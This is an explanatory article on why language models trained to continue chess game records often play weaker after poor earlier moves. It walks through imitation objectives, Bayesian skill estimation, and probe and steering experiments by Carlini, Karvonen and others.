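# Why language models trained on text often play games as if their opponent were weak, and what that implies about imitation objectives

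## The observation, and the terms needed to follow it

Language models can play chess by continuing the written record of a game. A model that has only learned to continue text produces the move that the players in the record would probably make. That move is often good, because most games people put online are played well, but it may not be the move most likely to win. If the record looks like a game between weak players, the model may play weakly even when it is capable of better. Hobbyists had noticed this by 2020, and researchers have since studied it, mostly in chess, where a computer can measure how good a move is. The wider issue is what a system learns when its training rewards it for copying people, whether or not they succeed.

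*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) gives an example. Carlini gave the start of a game record to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions and released that week. The opening lines named Garry Kasparov as White and Magnus Carlsen as Black, two of the best players in history, gave their ratings as 2900 and 2800, and listed the result as a draw. Three moves followed. Each side advanced the pawn in front of its king, and White then moved the king one square forward, written 2. Ke2. Players call this opening the Bongcloud and play it as a joke. It blocks White's queen and bishop and exposes the king. A serious opponent would bring out the pieces and keep the advantage. The model replied 2...Ke7, making the same bad move with Black's king.

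Carlini's explanation is that the model plays moves that make the text of the game record likely, rather than moves chosen to win. He guesses that when someone opens with the Bongcloud, the game is usually not serious and the opponent often joins in, as happened in a game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura.

That makes the example slightly awkward as evidence of *weak* play. Carlsen and Nakamura are strong players, and a record with a joke on move two and a draw in the header looks more like strong players fooling around than like beginners. Still, the example shows that the likely move and the good move can be completely different, even in a model that could otherwise beat Carlini.

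### What a next-token predictor learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in some models, single characters. During training, the model receives the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A next-token predictor is a model trained only in this way.

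The penalty depends on how well the model predicts the players' moves, not on who won. Suppose a position appears 100 times in the training games. In 60 of them the player grabbed a pawn and lost a piece for it, and in the other 40 the player found the right move. If the model gives the pawn grab probability p, its average penalty is −(0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 0.6. A perfect predictor therefore gives the mistake a probability of 60%, and any lower probability would increase its average penalty.

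How often the model makes this mistake depends on the temperature, a sampling setting. At temperature 1 the model picks moves in proportion to its probabilities, so it takes the pawn 60 times in 100. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between moves, so at 0.5 the 60 to 40 split becomes about 69 to 31. Near zero the model always plays its most probable move and, in this position, loses the piece every time. Lowering the temperature makes play less random, but the model still selects moves by how probable it predicts they are, rather than by how likely they are to win.

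The text is usually PGN, the standard text format for chess games. A PGN file begins with header lines for the players' names, their ratings and the result, then lists the moves in order. To get a move from a language model, the user gives it the record so far and has it continue the text. The record contains both players' moves, so the model has no side of its own. Carlini discovered this by accident when a colleague castled kingside, which PGN writes as O-O. Carlini had left no space after the move, so the likeliest continuation was one that changed it. The model produced "-O", which turned the colleague's move into O-O-O, castling queenside.

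Next-token prediction on game records is an imitation objective, a training goal that rewards matching what the demonstrators did, regardless of the result. Engineers also call this behaviour cloning. Training to win instead rewards the outcome, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts itself towards the choices that led to wins. In the example with the pawn, training to win would push the probability of the right move towards 100%, however many people had missed it. Carlini points out that machine-learning programs that played chess well had until then been trained to win, with designers building in the board, the pieces and the goal, and the programs improving by playing against themselves.

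### Ratings, blunders and engines

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

A player rated 100 points above the opponent should score about 0.64 per game, and one rated 400 points above about 0.91. So the header in Carlini's prompt described a close match between two elite players.

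A blunder is a move that sharply lowers the player's chance of winning. The threshold is a convention that varies between studies. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) counts a move as a blunder if it leaves the player's probability of winning more than 10 percentage points lower than the best available move would.

Researchers identify the best move using a chess engine, a program that searches through possible continuations and scores the positions they reach. Most studies use Stockfish, whose adjustable strength also makes it a convenient opponent. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) estimates the lowest level of Stockfish 16 at roughly 1300 Elo, but warns that precise figures are hard to obtain.

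The classical search method inside an engine assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply. At each of its own turns, the engine takes the move with the highest value, and at each of the opponent's turns, it assumes the reply that is worst for the engine. A classical engine will therefore not set a trap that fails against the correct reply, which is close to the opposite of what a predictor of human moves does.

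### The remark before 2023

The observation is older than Carlini's post. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) describes a game between Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The programmer Shawn Presser had set up GPT-2 to play chess by predicting the text of games. Alexander, who says he plays once every couple of years, lost a rook for nothing but still won by checkmate on move 26 because GPT-2 had given away its queen.

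The commenter Gurkenglas wrote that GPT-2 was only predicting how the game would continue, and that a blunder by the human might lead it to predict a game "between two blundering fools" and play accordingly. Another commenter, Tim Martin, had been thinking of GPT-2 as trying to win. He contrasted it with DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which gets better at winning as it trains, whereas GPT-2 would always play like the players in its data.

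A third commenter doubted that the distinction mattered. The people in the training games were presumably trying to win, so the commenter asked how anyone could tell a program that copies them from one that tries to win. The objection is fair, and it explains why predictors play as well as they do. Where good players reliably find the good move, predicting and winning require the same move. They differ only where the recorded players fail, or where the text so far suggests players who would fail.

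In the same comments, Gwern Branwen, who had passed the chess idea on to Presser, suggested a rival explanation, that Alexander did better than expected because his poor moves took the game outside GPT-2's training data. The lost queen fits this rather well. A commenter who analysed the game noted that the black queen's move to a5 is frequently a check on the white king. In this game, White's queen stood on e1 and could take it. GPT-2 seems to have played a familiar move in the wrong position, which would explain the blunder without assuming that it was playing as if its opponent were weak.

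In 2023, Carlini was left with the same two possible explanations. The model may have been adapting to the apparent skill of the players, or strange moves may have scrambled its internal picture of the board. Both predict that bad moves will be followed by bad replies, and a test he ran with chess puzzles did not separate them.

There is also an anecdote from outside chess, where a scrambled board can't explain the result. Alexander retold it on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, from the pseudonymous writer Janus. A user asked a GPT model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. On Alexander's reading, the model was completing a text about the question the first time rather than trying to answer it, and in the second text the character who answered was clever. One story proves little, but it illustrates the claim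 that the model had the ability all along and the preceding text determined whether it used it.

### Three meanings of "as if the opponent were weak"

The phrase covers three effects that have different causes and can even push play in different directions, so it helps to name each separately.

The effect that Gurkenglas described is weak play on both sides. When the record contains bad moves, the model's skill estimate goes down. This estimate is its internal guess, from the text so far, of how strong the players are. The model then gives more probability to the moves of weak players, for both White and Black. One player's bad moves affect the prediction for the other because people mostly play others of about their own strength, so in the training data a bad move by one player is some evidence that the other is weak too. The user mainly notices that the model's own play gets worse.

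The model behaves differently when someone asks it for a win, for example by putting a White victory in the header and letting it supply White's moves. This is outcome conditioning, which means asking a predictor for the moves that would appear in a game with a stated result. But among ordinary players, many of White's wins come from Black's mistakes. A trap that loses to the right reply can be quite typical of such games, so the model may set one, and the stated result already implies that Black will fall for it. One of Alexander's readers proposed something similar in 2020, which was to train the model's White play only on games that White won. That would remove White's losses from the training data but keep Black's mistakes and, if anything, make them more common.

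The third effect is that the model chooses an action as if its own later actions will be those of the average, weaker agent in the data. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this predictor-policy incoherence. For example, a sacrifice might win only if five accurate moves follow, and most players in the records who tried it might have made a mistake and lost. A model asked for a winning game will then tend to avoid the sacrifice, even if it would have found all five moves. The paper concludes that such models are overly conservative, which is nearly the opposite of the gambling that comes from counting on an opponent's mistakes.

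### Human moves were meant for human opponents

All three rest on the fact that the people in the data chose their moves with an opponent in mind. People set traps when they think the opponent will miss them, and keep the game simple when they fear the opponent. Even the first person to report on a game against Presser's GPT-2 wrote, in the comments on Slate Star Codex, that he had played as if against a human and stuck to solid chess without tricks. Game records contain the moves but not the reasoning behind them, so a model that copies the moves also copies the players' assumptions about their opponents.

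Maia-2 is a chess model trained to reproduce human moves, mistakes included, at a chosen level of skill. It takes the position on the board as input instead of the text of the game. It also takes two ratings, one for the player to move and one for the opponent, each sorted into one of 11 bands from below 1100 up to 2000 and above. The opponent's rating would be useless if people played the same way against everybody. Jiao and colleagues always set the two ratings equal in their experiments, so their results don't show how much the opponent's rating matters.

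One of Carlini's games may show such a borrowed assumption. The model reached a strong position against one of his colleagues, then gave up a rook on move 21 to attack the king. The attack looked dangerous but failed, and the colleague won. Carlini found this strikingly human. Unsound attacks often succeed between people because the defender panics or misses the one good reply, so such sacrifices are common in the records. However, the game would look the same if the model had simply miscalculated.

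### Which models the claim covers

The claim applies directly to pure next-token predictors, and Karvonen's experiment is a clean example. He trained two small models, of 25 and 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models started with random parameters and no rules of chess, and learned only to predict the next character of the move list. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the lowest level of Stockfish, although nothing in its training rewarded winning. The argument also applies to Maia-2, which is not a language model but has an imitation objective too.

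The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is not a pure example of a model trained to predict text, because OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions. The Bongcloud reply shows that it still tended to produce likely continuations after this training, at least when the prompt was in PGN, but not how much of that tendency remains in general.

The claim holds only in part for chat assistants. Their makers start from a predictor and then train it on its own outputs, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind reduces predictor-policy incoherence in a simplified setting with a clear reward, and they confirm the effect with small models in simple games. This happens because once the model's own actions make up the data, the average agent in the data is the model itself, so its predictions of its later moves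 become accurate. They hope that the result extends to language models but do not test it there. Also, rewarding polite and helpful answers does not reward winning at chess. Reasoning models are another step away from pure prediction because they get further training on problems with checkable answers. However, how well any current model plays chess is a separate question from which of its habits come from imitation.

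The choice of training games also matters. According to a December 2023 OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4's training data included PGN games only from players rated 1800 or higher. This filter raises the level of play that the model copies and presumably leaves few PGN games between real beginners. But it doesn't change the objective, and players rated 1800 also blunder and play against people.

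## How a move predictor estimates the players' skill

A player's skill affects almost every move they make, but a bare list of moves doesn't include the players' ratings. A predictor that ignored skill would treat beginners' and masters' games alike, so it would predict moves less well on average. Training therefore favours models that estimate the players' skill from the moves so far.

To find the best possible prediction, suppose that players come in a few levels of skill, and call the level s. A perfect predictor gives each move its real frequency after the record so far, and that frequency splits into cases, one for each level:

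p(move | record) = Σₛ p(s | record) × p(move | record, s)

The last term is the probability that players of level s would make the move in this game. The term before it is the skill estimate, the probability that the players are of level s given the record so far. The best prediction is thus an average over levels, weighted by how likely each level is. If the players are 80% likely to be beginners and 20% likely to be experts, a move that half of beginners and no experts would play gets a probability of 40%.

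The skill estimate follows from Bayes' rule:

p(s | record) ∝ p(s) × p(moves so far | s)

A move predictor's estimate of the players' skill starts at p(s), the share of training games from players of level s. Each new move then raises the probability of the levels at which that move is common and lowers the probability of the others.

These equations describe the ideal prediction, not how a neural network computes its predictions. A network could approximate the ideal without any internal quantity that corresponds to s, so researchers have to check whether a network has one.

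### Why the opponent's moves count

A game has two players, so s stands for a pair of skill levels. Websites match people by strength, so Black's blunders are evidence about White's level as well as Black's. *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* describes how Lichess and other platforms pair random opponents whom they believe to be of similar ability, so that both have a chance to win. Some matches are still uneven. Lichess gives every new account a rating of 1500, so a strong newcomer may meet much weaker opponents until their rating reflects their skill.

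*Structure constrained by metadata in networks of chess players* (Almeira, Schaigorodsky and colleagues, 2017) found that opponents' ratings differed by an average of 145 points in more than 15 million online games from chess.com and several other sites, and by 168 points in 7.7 million games played over the board. The gaps were narrower among top players, who have a particular reason to avoid weak opponents because they gain only a few rating points from a win but lose many after a loss. Much of the training data in this field comes from Lichess, where *Games analyzed*, a hobbyist's count of 448,306 games from November 2013, found an average gap of 150 points. The count is old, but it agrees well with the larger study.

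A gap of 150 points still matters, since the Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.70. But real opponents differ by a little over half as much as randomly paired players would. In the study by Almeira and colleagues, online players' average ratings roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 228 points, and two players picked at random from such a curve would differ by about 257 points on average. This benchmark is rough because some people play far more games than others.

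In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) wanted their model to learn how people play against much stronger or weaker opponents, but such games were scarce. They went through the games in batches of 20,000 and took at most 20 from each batch for any pairing of rating bands. They still had about 4.7 million games between two players rated below 1100, and only 228,477 between a player below 1100 and one above 2000. The imbalance among the original games must be larger, because the cap removes games only from the common pairings.

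### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the opponent's moves can matter. Strong players blunder on 2% of their moves and weak players on 15%. Half of all players are weak, and 90% of games pair two players of the same level. A model is supplying moves for White, who has played 10 moves without a blunder, while Black has blundered 3 times in 10 moves.

White has made 10 moves without a blunder. A weak player does this with probability 0.85^10, about 0.20, and a strong player with probability 0.98^10, about 0.82. On this evidence alone, the chance that White is weak is about 19%, and the predicted blunder rate for White's next move is 0.19 × 15% + 0.81 × 2%, or about 4.5%.

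Black's record raises the estimated probability that White is weak. Three blunders in 10 moves are about 156 times as likely from a weak player as from a strong one, so Black is almost certainly weak, and 90% of weak players have weak opponents. Averaged over Black's possible levels, Black's moves are about 8.5 times as likely if White is weak as if White is strong. White's own moves, which include no blunders, are about 4.15 times as likely if White is strong as if White is weak. The odds that White is weak are therefore 8.5 to 4.15, a probability of about 67%. White's predicted blunder rate becomes 0.67 × 15% + 0.33 × 2%, or about 10.7%.

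White has made no mistakes, yet the best prediction has White blundering more than twice as often as White's own moves would suggest. Fewer blunders by Black give a smaller effect, and clean play by Black improves the prediction for White:

| Black's blunders in 10 moves | Chance that White is weak | Predicted blunder rate for White |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 30% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 59% | 9.7% |
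| 3 | 67% | 10.7% |
| No information about Black | 19% | 4.5% |

Black's moves are evidence of White's skill only if the website tends to pair players of similar skill. If it paired players at random, Black's moves would be equally likely whether White was weak or strong, so the factor of 8.5 would become 1 and White's predicted blunder rate would stay at 4.5% however badly Black played. If 70% of games paired players of equal skill, the rate would be about 6.6%.

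Because the pairing gives one weak player in ten a strong opponent, Black's blunders can raise the odds that White is weak by at most a factor of 9. The effect of White's own moves has no such limit. Each clean move multiplies those odds by 0.85/0.98, or about 0.87. Even against an opponent who is certainly weak, White is more likely to be strong than weak after 16 clean moves, and after 30 the predicted blunder rate falls to about 3.5%. But a single blunder by White multiplies the odds by 7.5, which cancels about 14 clean moves.

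Raising the estimated chance that a player is weak doesn't change every predicted move. Both weak and strong players will take back a queen, for example. But suppose White can take a pawn and lose a piece for it. Weak players take the pawn 80% of the time and strong players 10%, and those who don't take it all play the same sound move. If the model estimates a 19% chance that White is weak, it assigns taking the pawn a probability of about 24%. If it estimates a 67% chance, that probability rises to about 57%. At a temperature near zero, the model would play the sound move in the first case and take the pawn in the second.

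The example treats moves as independent once the players' levels are known, but in a real game a player under attack has more ways to go wrong. It also ignores that people adjust their play to their opponent, though the effect seems to be small. Tang and colleagues tested this in Maia-2, which receives both players' ratings as inputs. Changing the opponent's rating altered the predicted move at most 6% of the time, while changing the rating of the player to move altered it up to 22% of the time. Because Maia-2 already has the mover's rating, the opponent's rating can't serve as a clue to it. This suggests that a PGN header with both ratings should also weaken the effect of the opponent's blunders in a language model, since the header already provides most of what those blunders would reveal about the model's own side.

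### How much a real game reveals

Real players don't come in two sharply different kinds, so a predictor learns their strength more slowly than in the example. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) used 1.2 million Lichess games to train a neural network that estimates both players' ratings after every move. The network, which is not a language model, takes in the board after each move and, in the full version, the time left on the clock.

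From the moves alone, the network's estimates were off by 239 rating points on average, compared with 346 for guessing the average rating every time. Adding clock times reduced the error to 182, but a plain list of moves doesn't include them. In games with less than half a minute per player, the network without clock times had an error of 269, worse than the 250 from guessing the average. At that speed, the moves apparently contain very little information about strength, or at least very little that this network could find.

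Omori and Tadepalli kept each player's rating out of the estimate for the other so that the network would learn about chess. Opponents usually have similar ratings, so the network could otherwise have simply predicted a number close to the opponent's rating. It still receives both players' moves, so it can use one player's mistakes as evidence about the other.

In one real game, White put a knight where a bishop could take it, and White's estimated rating fell from 1255 to 1241. The player's actual rating was 1224. The 14-point drop is far smaller than the swings in the invented example, presumably because players at that level lose pieces fairly often.

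In a very fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, the network's final estimates were 1459 and 1460. Omori and Tadepalli point out that the average rating in their data was around 1500 and that games between such strong players were scarce. In Bayesian terms, the starting estimate favored ordinary players so heavily that the moves didn't overcome it. Training on games between similarly rated opponents would also explain why the two estimates were nearly identical.

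### Looking for the estimate inside a language model

Omori and Tadepalli's network was trained by comparing its estimates with the correct ratings, but Karvonen's two small language models were trained only on strings of moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without names, ratings or results. If these models estimate skill, they learned to because it helps them predict the next character.

Karvonen looked for the estimate with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a fact can be read from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. Each layer of these models produces 512 such numbers at each character. The probe multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the language model unchanged. Because a probe can compute so little, a successful one suggests that the model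 has already done most of the computation needed to determine the fact.

His first probe tried to predict White's exact rating between turns 25 and 35, when the players have had time to show their strength. It was off by 150 points on average, but a probe on an untrained network of the same design was off by only 215. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is rarely far wrong, and even a person would struggle to tell a 1700 player from a 1900 player. The narrow range is also a reason not to treat 150 as better than Omori and Tadepalli's 239, which came from a different set of games.

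Karvonen then left out the middle of the range and had the probe classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. On the larger model, the probe was right 90.5% of the time, against 69.3% on the untrained network. For the smaller model, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%. An untrained network still preserves some information about its input text, which probably explains why its score is so high. Training added roughly 20 percentage points, which is better evidence than the raw accuracy that the models learned something about skill.

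The probes also hint at how the models use the skill estimate. They read skill most accurately at the last layer, but read the positions of the pieces most accurately at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model and layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. Karvonen suggests that the models compute the board and the possible moves in parallel with the skill estimate, which then influences the choice of move near the end of the network. This would match the averaging formula. But the skill probes on untrained networks also improved in deeper layers, which he found peculiar and did not explain, so the pattern across layers is weak evidence.

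Because opponents usually have similar ratings, a probe trained to predict White's rating can also succeed by using the strength of Black's play. The 90.5% result therefore doesn't show whether the model keeps a separate estimate for each player or a single estimate for the whole game. The difference matters mainly when a strong player faces a weak one, because a single estimate would make the model expect similar mistakes from both, even after many good moves by the stronger player. A test on uneven games could show which kind of estimate the model keeps.

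Bad moves appear to lower the estimate. When Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games that began with 20 random moves, it classed 99.4% of them as low-skill. But random moves are much worse than ordinary human mistakes, and the probe had only two possible outputs, so we can infer little from this result about how much a typical blunder changes the estimate. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information when it picks a move. Karvonen tested that separately by steering the models towards higher or lower skill.

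### How the choice of games sets the starting estimate

Before the first move, a predictor without a header has only its prior over the players' skill, p(s), which depends on the games developers put into the training data. In the best-known example, OpenAI included only chess games between players rated 1800 or higher in GPT-4's pretraining data, the text the model learned to predict before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant. OpenAI described this filter in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

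Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, thought that this data explained why no language model from outside OpenAI had yet shown any talent for chess. Karvonen, commenting online as karvonenadam, guessed from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's ability that its training data included a similar collection, but OpenAI's statement doesn't confirm this because it covers only GPT-4. The figure of 1800 is also inexact, because ratings aren't comparable across kinds of chess. According to Tang and colleagues, a Lichess player rated 1800 in rapid games is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in the faster blitz games.

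If developers in the worked example remove nine out of ten games that involve a weak player, the predicted blunder rate at the start of a game falls from 8.5% to about 3.3%. But after White's 10 clean moves and Black's 3 blunders, it is still about 9.5%, not much below the original 10.7%. The rate stays high because Black is probably weak, and 90% of the weak players left in the data still have weak opponents. The filter therefore improves the model's play in ordinary games but does little to stop it from playing worse against a bad opponent.

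A filter that removes every game below 1800 has a stronger effect, because it leaves no games between beginners for the model to copy. If the opponent then plays like a beginner, the record is unlike any game that remains. The formula gives the best prediction for records that occur in the data, but it doesn't determine what a network will do with other records. The model may also have seen weaker games elsewhere in its training text, in another format.

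Some researchers have balanced the ratings instead of excluding the lowest-rated games. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a set of Lichess blitz and rapid games sampled so that the average rating of the two players was balanced between 800 and 3000. *UniMaia* (2026), which presents a chess model that follows written instructions, also divides its games by rating range to cover different skill levels better. Such sampling makes games between very strong or very weak players more common than they are on Lichess. Opponents can still tend to have similar ratings, however, since two similarly rated players can have any average.

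Games between unequal players would weaken the link directly. karvonenadam reported that a language model trained entirely on data from Stockfish played 100 to 200 Elo points higher in his tests against Stockfish, though he cautioned that this choice of opponent may have favoured it. The training data included a small share of games between Stockfish and a program that made random moves, which he hoped would make the model more robust. In those games, terrible moves by one side are no sign of weakness in the other, so they could teach a model not to play worse when its opponent does. He did not report how much of the improvement, if any, came from them.

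## Tests of whether poor earlier moves make the model play worse

A model could estimate the players' skill without using the estimate to choose its moves. To test whether bad earlier moves cause worse play, researchers have to change the game record and measure how well the model plays next. Two such experiments found large drops in playing strength. But the altered records were also very strange, so the drops may not have come from a low skill estimate.

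### One position, two histories

Carlini tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on chess puzzles from Lichess, which are positions from real games where the player has to find the winning moves. The puzzle database stores only the position, but the model needs a list of moves, so he looked up the original games and gave the model their moves up to the start of each puzzle. The model passed only if it found every move of the solution, and an illegal move counted as a failure.

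He then used a program called proofgame to construct a second history for the same position, using only legal moves. The resulting games are absurd. In his example, a player loses the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, and then gives the knight away. The best move hardly ever depends on how the position arose, yet the model did only half as well after the absurd histories as after the real ones.

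The scoring exaggerates the drop. If a solution has two moves and the model finds each of them 80% of the time, it solves 64% of the puzzles. At 57% per move it solves only 32%, so the score halves when per-move accuracy falls by less than a third. The model may also have seen some of the real games in training, but it almost certainly had not seen the constructed ones.

The test also can't show that the *opponent's* bad moves matter. Suppose a perfect engine gives every position a value for the side the model is playing. A perfect move leaves this value unchanged, a mistake by the model's side lowers it, and a mistake by the opponent raises it. Adding up the whole game gives:

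value at the end = value at the start + opponent's mistakes − own side's mistakes

Any two histories that lead from the same start to the same position must have the same difference between the two sides' mistakes. If the absurd history contains an extra ten pawns' worth of mistakes by the opponent, it also contains an extra ten pawns' worth by the model's own side. A player's own blunders are much better evidence of that player's skill than the opponent's blunders are, so the blunders by the model's side could account for most of the effect.

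Sensitivity to history also doesn't prove that a model is estimating skill. The route to a position matters for at least one other chess program, though Carlini knew of none. Leela, a neural network trained to win, takes past board positions as part of its input. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that altering those positions sometimes changed Leela's output a lot, for unclear reasons. The researchers then trained Leela to behave the same with or without the history, and it played as well as before. Leela has no obvious use for an estimate of human skill, so unusual input alone can apparently change a model's output in this way.

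Earlier moves can help a model predict what a person will play, and not only because they reveal the person's skill. *Otter* (2026) describes a model of human play that receives the last 20 moves as well as the position. Adding the moves raised its accuracy in predicting the human's choice by 5.24 percentage points over a version that received only the position. The moves and information about time together helped in all 11 rating bands. Since players within a band are of similar strength, the earlier moves probably also carry other information, such as what a player is planning.

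### Games that begin with random moves

Karvonen measured the results of whole games. His two small models, both trained only to predict the next token, played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level from the normal starting position, and 5,000 more in which the first 20 moves were random. He counted a draw as half a win. If a game reached 90 turns, he stopped it and gave the win to any side that was ahead by more than one pawn in Stockfish's evaluation.

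After the random moves, the larger model's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the smaller model's from 49.6% to 15.7%.

Random moves often give one side a large advantage, but this doesn't seem to explain the fall in win rates. If the starting positions decided the games by luck, win rates would move towards 50%, yet the smaller model's win rate started at almost exactly 50% and still fell. In an online discussion, karvonenadam also reported a control experiment between two levels of Stockfish. Level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 from the normal start, 81.2% after 20 random moves and 77.9% after 40, with a margin of error of about 1 point, so a stronger player can evidently still win from these positions.

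The control is imperfect because the stronger level always played White, and moving first may be worth more in a chaotic position. In a second pairing, level 15 scored 65.5% against level 9 from the normal start but 72.8% after 20 random moves, and karvonenadam wasn't sure what to make of this. He considered the first pairing more relevant because its levels are closer to the language models' strength.

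Stockfish chooses its moves by searching from the current position, so an unusual history of earlier moves does not affect it. The control therefore leaves several explanations open for the language models' decline. They may have lowered their estimate of the players' skill, tracked the pieces less accurately, or been trained on too few such positions.

Karvonen tested the skill explanation by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour without retraining. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 between weak ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a skill vector. He added a small multiple of this vector at several layers in some runs, and subtracted it in others, while the model read the game record and chose its moves.

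| Model and start | No steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector recovered half of what the larger model had lost after the random moves and 46% of what the smaller one had, so the models still had the ability to play better but were not using it. By the Elo formula, the random moves lowered the larger model's rating against this opponent by about 420 points, and adding the vector restored about 230 of them.

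This is the best evidence so far that a low skill estimate causes weak play. It fits the skill probe's results, which classed nearly all games with random openings as low-skill. From the normal start, the vector added only 2.7 points for the larger model and 5.2 for the smaller, so a general improvement in play seems unlikely to explain the full effect.

Even so, Karvonen reported the best results from several settings, which probably overstates the vector's effect somewhat. Strong and weak players' games also differ in more than skill. By turn 30, beginners' games may contain odder positions, and the vector might partly work by making the model treat the game as a normal one. A second vector, taken from the probe he had trained to recognise skill, raised the larger model to 42.2% after random moves, almost as much as the first, but the smaller model to only 24.7%.

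Karvonen suggests that the gain from the normal start was small because the average training game was at 1,690 Elo, above the models' ability, so they were already playing about as well as they could. A network of this size can play better, though. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained copies of his larger model further on the games of individual grandmasters, and every copy became stronger than the original. But that training may have given the copies new ability rather than bringing out what they already had.

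Subtracting the vector lowered both models' Elo ratings by about 490 points in games from the normal starting position. This is weaker evidence, because almost any large disturbance to a network can make it play badly. Karvonen guarded against this by requiring more than 98% of moves to be legal. That requirement is fairly loose, since a model at exactly 98% would make an illegal move in more than half of games with 40 moves per side.

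### Could the model have lost track of the board?

A language model that reads only a list of moves has to infer where the pieces are. Strange sequences are rare in its training data, so it may misplace some pieces and choose a move that would be sensible in a different position. This would explain Carlini's puzzle result just as well as a low estimate of the players' skill. His absurd games, with wandering pieces and promotions to knights, seem especially likely to cause such errors.

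Confusion explains the steering result less well. The skill vector is the same in every game, so it contains no information about where the pieces are in a given game. If the model had a bishop on the wrong square, it is hard to see how the vector could correct that. But steering recovered only half of the loss, and confusion may explain some of the rest.

Illegal moves offer a rough check, because a model that has lost track of the board should make more of them. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023), gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played 73 games against Stockfish that began with 10 random moves, and it made an illegal move in only two (2.7%). In 439 games from ordinary starts, 70 included output that was not a legal move. In most of these, the model had written "1-0", which amounts to resigning as Black, begun a comment, or promoted a pawn without naming the new piece. Excluding such cases,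 which were not errors about the board, 1.4% of the games contained an illegal move. Two games with illegal moves after random openings are too few to show a real difference.

The model could therefore track the board accurately enough to keep moving legally after a strange opening, but perhaps not accurately enough to play well. For example, it may have tracked which squares its knight could reach but lost track of a bishop defending one of them. Acher did not estimate the model's strength in these games because the random moves soon gave one side a clear advantage.

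A better test would measure how accurately the board can be read from the model's internal activations. Karvonen also trained probes to identify the piece on each square, and they were right for 99.6% of squares in ordinary Lichess games, or about one wrong square in every four positions. Running the same probes on games with random openings would show whether the error rate rises, and by how much. The puzzle tests would be more informative if they counted illegal answers separately from legal but wrong ones. An increase mainly in illegal answers would suggest that the model represents the board less accurately.

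Chat models have more trouble with the rules, so the confusion explanation is more plausible for them. In Acher's games, gpt-4 produced illegal output in 30 of 94 games against Stockfish and 26 of 85 against a program that moved at random. Nearly all of the illegal outputs against Stockfish were real chess errors. According to Willison, the blogger Dynomight asked models to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing a new one, to help them reconstruct the board. So we can't conclude much about a chat model's skill estimate from bad play after a strange opening.

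### Changing the header instead of the moves

A simpler test is to give a model the same position and the same earlier moves, but change both players' ratings in the header from 2800 to 1000. Any decline in play must then come from the header, since the moves are no harder to follow. Existing header tests don't quite do this.

Carlini wrote that the high ratings in his header don't matter much, but chose not to test this. Acher compared two headers for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The first described a world championship game between Magnus Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. The second described a tournament game between two invented players, "MVL, Magnus" and "Ivanchuk, Ian", rated 2737 and 2612. The model's estimated strength was 1742 Elo with the first header and 1752 with the second.

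Both headers describe very strong players, so the result is only weak evidence of what a low rating would do. Also, only 99 games used the second header, and chance alone could easily shift such an estimate by 35 points. The method can detect larger effects, though, since raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 with the first header lowered the estimate from 1742 to 1519.

Both headers also recorded a win for White, so Acher did not test the effect of the stated result. When the model played Black, the header therefore recorded a loss for the model. Across all games against Stockfish, its estimated strength was 1671 as Black and 1715 as White, a gap that the usual advantage of moving first could explain. The header may have had more influence on how games ended. The model wrote "1-0" 49 times, nearly always as Black, and the position was clearly lost in 44 of the 48 such games that he checked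 with Stockfish. This is a natural ending for a text predictor, because strong players usually resign such positions and the header already gives the score.

*ChessGPT* (2023) comes closer to the right comparison. Its base model is a language model with about 3 billion parameters, further trained on chess games and writing about chess. The researchers stated different ratings in the prompt and scored the model's moves by how often such moves had led to wins in real games. Random moves would score about 50. The model scored 59.4 ± 1.0 when the stated rating was 700–1000 and 59.8 ± 1.0 when it was 2700–3000.

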